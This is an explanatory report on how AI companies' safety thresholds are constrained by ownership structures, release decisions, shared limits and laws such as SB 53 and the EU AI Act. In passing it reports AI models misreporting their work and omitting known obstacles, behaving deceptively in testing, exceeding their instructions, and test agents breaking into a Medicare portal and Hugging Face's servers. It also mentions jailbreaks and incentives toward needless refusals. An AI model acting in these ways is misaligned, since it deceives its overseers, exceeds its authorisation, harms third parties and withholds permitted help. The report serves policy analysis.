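Anthropic built restraints into its ownership structure. Its public offering filing, dated 26 October 2026, describes two powers that ordinary shareholders lack. According to Fortune's report on the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders own a separate company whose single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters.

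Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the shareholder vote through a holding company, so they can block any ordinary shareholder resolution, such as one demanding that Anthropic loosen its safeguards to increase profits. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing this majority. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

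The founders' vote protects the company's thresholds from investors but not from the founders, who include the chief executive, so it mostly strengthens management. Only the trust can act against management, and only indirectly. It can't veto the release of a model, but it can choose directors who would stop the release or replace the chief executive.

How well the trust could withstand a dispute depends on who can change its terms. Fortune reports that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote, it is enough to block a supermajority but not to form one, so the founders and investors would need each other's support to weaken the trust.

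The trust has not faced a clear public test. The closest was in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Under the policy then in force, such a change required the board's approval but only consultation with the trust. The change went ahead, so the trustees either agreed with it or lacked the means or the will to stop it. Outsiders can't tell which, though the answer matters a great deal for the next dispute.

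### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's clearest act of restraint depended on its own managers. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what the user had authorised and on telling the user what work it had done.

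OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra that summer. In August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, initially to a limited group, and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI described a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that applied even before staff could use the model.

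The September decision went further because OpenAI gave up a planned product instead of adding safeguards to it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to go ahead, since the model could handle more demanding tasks with less human help. At the end of July, it had also closed its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that senior staff in other teams took over the work. Closing the team evidently did not stop OpenAI from acting on a bad result two months later.

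Other pressures favoured caution, however. OpenAI's test agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the cancellation, and Sam Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day. Releasing a model that exceeded its instructions could have been very damaging just then. Business customers also dislike an agent that misreports its work, so safety and product quality were both reasons for caution in this case.

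The sacrifice was also temporary, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for one test of professional work, on which the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. Beaumont called the September decision a delay and Stanciuc called it a cancellation. Both descriptions are reasonable, since OpenAI abandoned one version but continued the series.

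It is less clear whether the new model met the standard that the old one failed. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults Jain had described. OpenAI also adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests after finding that it had become easier to jailbreak.

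Suppose GPT-6 Astra misreported its work in 4% of tests, GPT-6.1 in 9% and GPT-6.2 in 6% (these figures are invented). OpenAI treated the two later models consistently if its bar was 7%, but if the bar was "no worse than the last release", GPT-6.2 should have failed too. Neither Stanciuc nor Beaumont gives a score for GPT-6.1 or a number for the bar, so the public accounts of the cancellation don't show whether OpenAI was consistent.

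### How much one cancelled release can prove

The cancellation shows that OpenAI does not always release a model when it has a commercial reason to. It also shows that the company's tests can find a fault in time and that its safety staff can persuade managers to act on the result. It is much weaker evidence of how often this will happen.

Suppose one observer thinks OpenAI would hold back such a model nine times out of ten, and another thinks three times out of ten. A single cancellation is three times as likely if the first observer is right, so someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now give the first a 75% probability. Three cancellations in a row, under similar conditions, would raise that to about 96%.

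Even then, the cases would have to be comparable. OpenAI already had a strong model on sale, and the political mood favoured restraint. A harder case would be a model that failed by a small margin while a rival was taking OpenAI's customers and outsiders weren't paying attention. Cancelled launches are also more likely to be reported than waived tests, because a company that waives a failed test has good reason to keep quiet.

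### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Three days after the cancellation became public, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dispute concerned two informal commitments, to let staff disagree openly about safety and to let outside evaluators see enough to do their work. The evaluator in this case was METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR published a detailed report on the break-in in late August.

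OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give more specific reasons (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of that job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

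*Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the researchers addressed their letter, published on 8 October, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

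Both accounts may be partly true. An employee assigned to brief an evaluator can still share something a confidentiality policy forbids, particularly if the policy is vague about evaluators. Companies also have legitimate secrets, including security details that could help an attacker. The dispute depends on what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised, and neither side has published enough to settle it.

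The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whichever account is right. If staff don't know which disclosure might end their careers, they will tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI never formally restricts access. By contrast, OpenAI had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers raised. The two events suggest that staff can influence a release from inside the company but take a greater risk when they deal with outsiders. This reading is tentative because it rests on two cases, one of them disputed.

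What evaluators can publish also depends on the companies' cooperation. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and gave the companies approval over non-public evidence. This probably persuaded the companies to share more, but it also let them limit what readers could learn.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described in 2024 how platforms prioritise a safety team for a while, then lose enthusiasm and cut its funding. Some employees speak out, and the company breaks up the team and says its work is everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's closure of its preparedness team partly fits that description, though named senior staff kept responsibility for particular risks.

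### Who can end each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who can end or avoid it | What happened when it became costly |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council | Twitter's management | Dissolved within seven weeks of the sale |
| Meta's fact-checking in the US | Meta's management | Ended after about eight years |
| Oversight Board rulings on posts | Meta has promised to obey them, but can change the rules they rest on | Meta set a fixed term for Trump's suspension |
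| Oversight Board recommendations | Meta's management can decline them | Meta refused to suspend Hun Sen |
| Anthropic's trust | Not management alone, if the 2023 terms for amendment still apply | No clear test yet |
| OpenAI's bar for releasing a model | OpenAI's management | Kept in September 2026 |
| Outside evaluation at OpenAI | OpenAI's management | Disputed |

Only the Oversight Board and Anthropic's trust let outsiders make formal decisions that managers are supposed to accept. The Board relies on Meta to carry out its rulings, so its main sanction is the embarrassment that open defiance would cause. The trust's power to elect directors is harder to ignore because it is part of how Anthropic is governed. But the trust can change a policy only by replacing directors, and trustees may hesitate to do something so drastic over a single threshold.

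### A limit that laboratories would share

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories jointly commit to limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and revise those limits over time, The Next Web reported. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

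The proposal addresses Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its own pause, that a careful developer falls behind while others continue. Suppose two laboratories each earn 10 if both respect a limit. If only one breaks it, that one earns 14 and the other earns 3. If both break it, each earns 6. Each laboratory therefore earns more by breaking the limit, whether the other respects it (14 instead of 10) or breaks it (6 instead of 3). An agreement without a penalty doesn't change this. A penalty of 5 would make breaking the limit the worse choice in both cases (9 instead of 10, or 1 instead of 3), but somebody would have to detect the breach and impose the penalty.

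Detecting a breach requires a measure of ability that every laboratory accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in 20, its perplexity is 20. A better model that gives the correct word a probability of one in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of an answer.

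On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This training can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

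Kaplan objects to the metric but not to the idea of a shared limit, and his willingness to publish figures is a modest sign of cooperation. So far the proposal has no agreed limit and no penalty. Any laboratory could also refuse to join, leaving the others with the same choice Anthropic faced in February.

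## Laws and other outside constraints

A shared limit needs someone to detect and penalise breaches, and governments can do both. How much this stabilises a harm threshold depends on what the law punishes. A few laws set the threshold themselves, most clearly those on child sexual abuse material. Most newer laws regulate how a company sets, publishes and changes its own threshold.

### The floor under child safety

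In the United States, distributing or knowingly possessing sexual images of children is a federal crime, and Section 230 doesn't protect platforms from federal criminal charges. A platform that learns of such an image on its service must report it to a national clearinghouse and can be fined if it doesn't. Neither a new owner nor a president acting without Congress can remove this threshold.

X is a good test because Elon Musk loosened many of its other rules. In the archived policies HIIG examined, X tightened its rules on children while dropping those on misinformation. It banned most images of physical abuse and created a category for footage of minors fighting, which it may remove or show to fewer people. It also deleted an exception for non-sexual nudity of minors in scientific, educational or artistic contexts.

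Criminal law explains why X kept its ban on sexual images, but not why it added other child-safety restrictions. For example, X restricted footage of two teenagers fighting, which is usually legal in the United States. A better explanation is probably that nobody campaigns for looser child-safety rules. X's pronoun rule is better evidence of what legal compulsion alone can do, because Musk objected to the rule and X applies it only where local law requires it.

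The law also does more to keep a company's written rules strict than to make the company enforce them. Federal law requires platforms to report the child sexual abuse images they find, but not to search for them. A company could keep the strictest wording while cutting the staff and software that look for violations.

Even this widely supported threshold excludes some harmless images, such as the medical and artistic ones that X's deleted exception had protected. In 2021 Google closed the account of a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The *New York Times* later reported that Google still refused to restore the account after police had cleared him. A company that risks prosecution for allowing an illegal image, but only bad publicity for blocking a harmless one, will accept many wrongly blocked images.

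The European Union has now set a similar legal minimum for AI. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that, from 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that generate sexually explicit content of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban leaves companies far less discretion over requests like those Grok's users made in January. It is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

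### Germany's deadlines for removal

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from January 2018 to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. It set deadlines for acting on users' complaints about posts that were already criminal, and created no new speech offences. A network had 24 hours to remove a "manifestly unlawful" post and generally seven days for other unlawful ones. It faced fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures, and had to publish regular reports if it received more than 100 complaints a year.

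The platforms' first reports, for the first half of 2018, don't support the simplest version of the critics' prediction, that platforms would delete nearly everything users complained about. The critics expected this because the law punished platforms for leaving up an unlawful post but not for removing a lawful one.

| Platform | Items reported under NetzDG | Share removed or blocked |
|---|---|---|
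| Twitter | 264,818 | 11% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 27% |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21% |

Facebook's total was so low partly because its complaint form was hard to find. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for publishing an incomplete count of complaints, but the fine did not address Facebook's threshold.

These figures can't rule out over-removal, because they leave out most deletions. Platforms generally checked a reported post against their own global rules first, and many complaints never went through the NetzDG form. A platform could have avoided the German deadlines by making its global rules stricter, but Mchangama and colleagues found no uniform jump in hate-speech rules after 2018.

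The Future of Free Speech, the project behind *Scope Creep*, later examined comments that had disappeared from Facebook and YouTube pages in France, Germany and Sweden in 2023. It judged between 87.5% and 99.7% of them legal, depending on the country and platform. These percentages don't measure the effect of NetzDG. Even without the law, platforms and page owners would delete spam, insults and off-topic remarks, nearly all of which are legal.

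### What Europe kept

The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of NetzDG in 2024. It leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws and regulates how platforms handle that content. A platform must let people report illegal posts, tell users why it removed their posts, and let them appeal. These rules correct part of the imbalance in NetzDG, because someone whose lawful post is removed now has a remedy too. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create for matters such as elections and public health, take reasonable measures to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

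For speech that is legal but unpleasant, the Act mostly requires a company to publish its rules and apply them fairly, without prescribing what the rules are. Meta could therefore introduce its looser hate-speech wording in Europe as well as elsewhere. Meta ended its fact-checking programme first in the United States and kept it longer in Europe. The duty to reduce risks probably contributed to that, since Meta would have had to defend ending the programme to a regulator.

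X deleted its policies on COVID-19 and crisis misinformation without keeping a European version, and in May 2023 it left the EU's code of practice on disinformation, which was then voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers, not for how much hateful or false content X allowed.

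Europe thus preserved the removal of illegal posts and added rights of appeal, but it did little to preserve the stricter thresholds that Meta and X had once applied to legal speech. A private gatekeeper can go further than a government in limiting legal speech. After Google revised its Play Store policy, threatening posts fell, including on topics where most posts were legal.

### What the AI laws require

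California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts the main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

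The developer must review the framework every year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

Developers now have a legal duty to follow their frameworks, whereas breaking one used to bring only embarrassment. But legislators let each company set its own threshold. For example, a developer's framework might require a delay when a model could help a trained biologist build a weapon. The developer could then rewrite it to require a delay only when a model could help a novice build one, and give competition as the reason. If it published the change and the reason on time, it would meet the law's requirement for revisions. It might even be able to release a model under the new text before explaining the revision, although it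 would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time of release.

The EU's approach gives a regulator more room to question the level of risk a company accepts. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers can comply by following a Code of Practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that managing risk will often require at least state-of-the-art methods. Their frameworks must ensure that the remaining risks are "acceptable", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A company still proposes what counts as acceptable, but the EU's AI Office can disagree.

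Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. Zhu points out that the AI Office therefore already has what it needs to calculate a silent revision rate for every signatory. Publication requirements alone may not help other readers much, since the share of silent changes did not fall after California's law took effect. That law also doesn't define "material modification", so companies decide for themselves which edits need a justification.

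Neither regime contains much about everyday refusals. Abraham and Bucknall observe that most legal duties apply to the model, while companies often change an assistant's behaviour through the classifiers and system prompts around it. For instance, Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards without changing the model's name, and it isn't clear that such an edit counts as a substantial modification of the model. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a company to disclose or retest when a system gains a capability, its behaviour drifts measurably, or the company replaces an important component. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in the public interest, which would help outside auditors whose access depends on a company's terms of service.

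One argument for starting with disclosure is the "evidence dilemma" described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws later. On that view, letting companies set their own thresholds is not a failure of the law, provided that officials can check what the companies report.

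### California's first tests

The first public allegation that a company had breached SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated as "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for models at that risk level.

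OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability but admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. It also conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Attorney General's office declined to comment, and no penalty appears to have followed.

A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to make them vague. Tyler Johnston, the head of the Midas Project, complained that the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. If OpenAI's framework had clearly required the safeguards for every high-risk model, OpenAI would have had to add them, rewrite the framework before release or risk a penalty. Because the wording was ambiguous, it could instead argue that the safeguards weren't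 required.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another limit of SB 53. Mission Local reports that an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

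California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but that it disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has tested these claims.

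Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. He also wants a court order to stop the alleged practices. That could constrain OpenAI more than a modest fine would, because OpenAI couldn't change the order on its own, as it can its Preparedness Framework.

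In the same month, four advocacy groups asked for an injunction against five AI developers, including Anthropic and Google. Their case, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also relies on the older law.

### Europe's powers over models

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now inspect models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

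That is enough to affect a decision about a release. In the earlier invented example, a developer would lose $500 million by keeping a promise to hold back a model, and $100 million through damage to its reputation by breaking it. One California penalty of $1 million would hardly change the comparison, but a European fine of around $600 million would reverse it if the developer thought the fine was likely.

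So far, the Commission has asked questions:

- On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes.
- On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
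- In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports.

The unit that evaluates models had just 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. A large maximum fine deters little if the regulator learns of a breach only when the company announces it.

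### Lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Liability can change a company's harm threshold by changing its expected costs, without any official deciding where the threshold should be. Suppose a looser rule on self-harm would earn a company $30 million a year but lead to five more lawsuits, each with a 20% chance of costing it $40 million. The expected cost is 5 × 0.2 × $40 million, or $40 million, which is more than the looser rule would earn, so the company should keep the stricter one. *Raine v. OpenAI* and similar suits can have this effect before any verdict, because a company has to plan for the possibility of losing.

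The expected cost of lawsuits may be close to zero for diffuse harms such as political bias. Developers also face much more legal risk from harmful answers than from wrongful refusals, because a bereaved family can sue over a harmful answer but a biologist can rarely sue over a pointless refusal. This pushes thresholds towards refusal even where refusing does more harm than answering.

The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it began that summer, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant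 costs and change how it designs its models.

A deception inquiry can cost a company legal fees, take up its executives' time and end in a settlement that restricts it for years. This gives the company a reason to keep its existing safety promises to consumers. It also gives lawyers a reason to delete promises the company might later break, because a deception case needs a claim that turned out to be misleading. The inquiry could therefore raise or lower the assistant's harm threshold.

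### Objections to fixing thresholds by law

The most common objection is that laws push companies to remove or refuse too much. The evidence only partly supports this, since platforms rejected most of the early complaints under Germany's NetzDG. Legislators can reduce the problem by also guarding against excessive removal and refusal. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users appeal moderation decisions, and China, for a very different purpose, caps refusals of acceptable questions at 5%.

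China's rules also illustrate a more serious objection, that a government can use the same powers to protect itself. Whether a threshold set by the state is a good one depends on the state's reasons for setting it. Russian legislators introduced a bill modelled on NetzDG in July 2017, weeks after the German parliament passed the original. In the United States, the same administration that put export controls on Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak also punished Anthropic for refusing to allow two military uses. The FTC inquiry doesn't look like part of that dispute, since it also covers OpenAI, but a regulator that can demand documents and testimony can choose its targets for political reasons. Independent courts are the main protection against this, and in Anthropic's case the courts disagreed with each other.

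Laws also change under pressure, as company rules do. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry then weakened SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The EU amendment that banned sexualised AI images also postponed the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027.

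Courts can also strike down a law. In December 2025, xAI challenged a separate California law that requires developers to disclose their training data, calling it unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

Still, a law usually takes longer to change than a company policy and requires more people to agree. Meta rewrote its hate-speech rules in six weeks with a dozen advisers. Repealing SB 53 would take a vote in both houses of California's legislature. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois. A developer that wanted to escape all three laws would have to get each state to repeal its own or get the federal government to override them.

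Federal override is the biggest threat to American state AI laws. California's SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it, and wherever it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In late 2025 some members of Congress tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general opposed it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). President Trump instead issued an executive order discouraging state regulation (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Such an order can direct federal agencies and lawyers to work against state laws, but it can't repeal them.

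SB 53 remained in force at the start of December 2026, and the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. The Next Web reported in October that a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would override some state laws, and that after safety advocates objected, the company promised to rewrite that part. A federal law could make thresholds more stable by binding every developer. It could also replace three modest state laws with something weaker, and a developer would then need to get only one law changed to loosen the rules nationwide.
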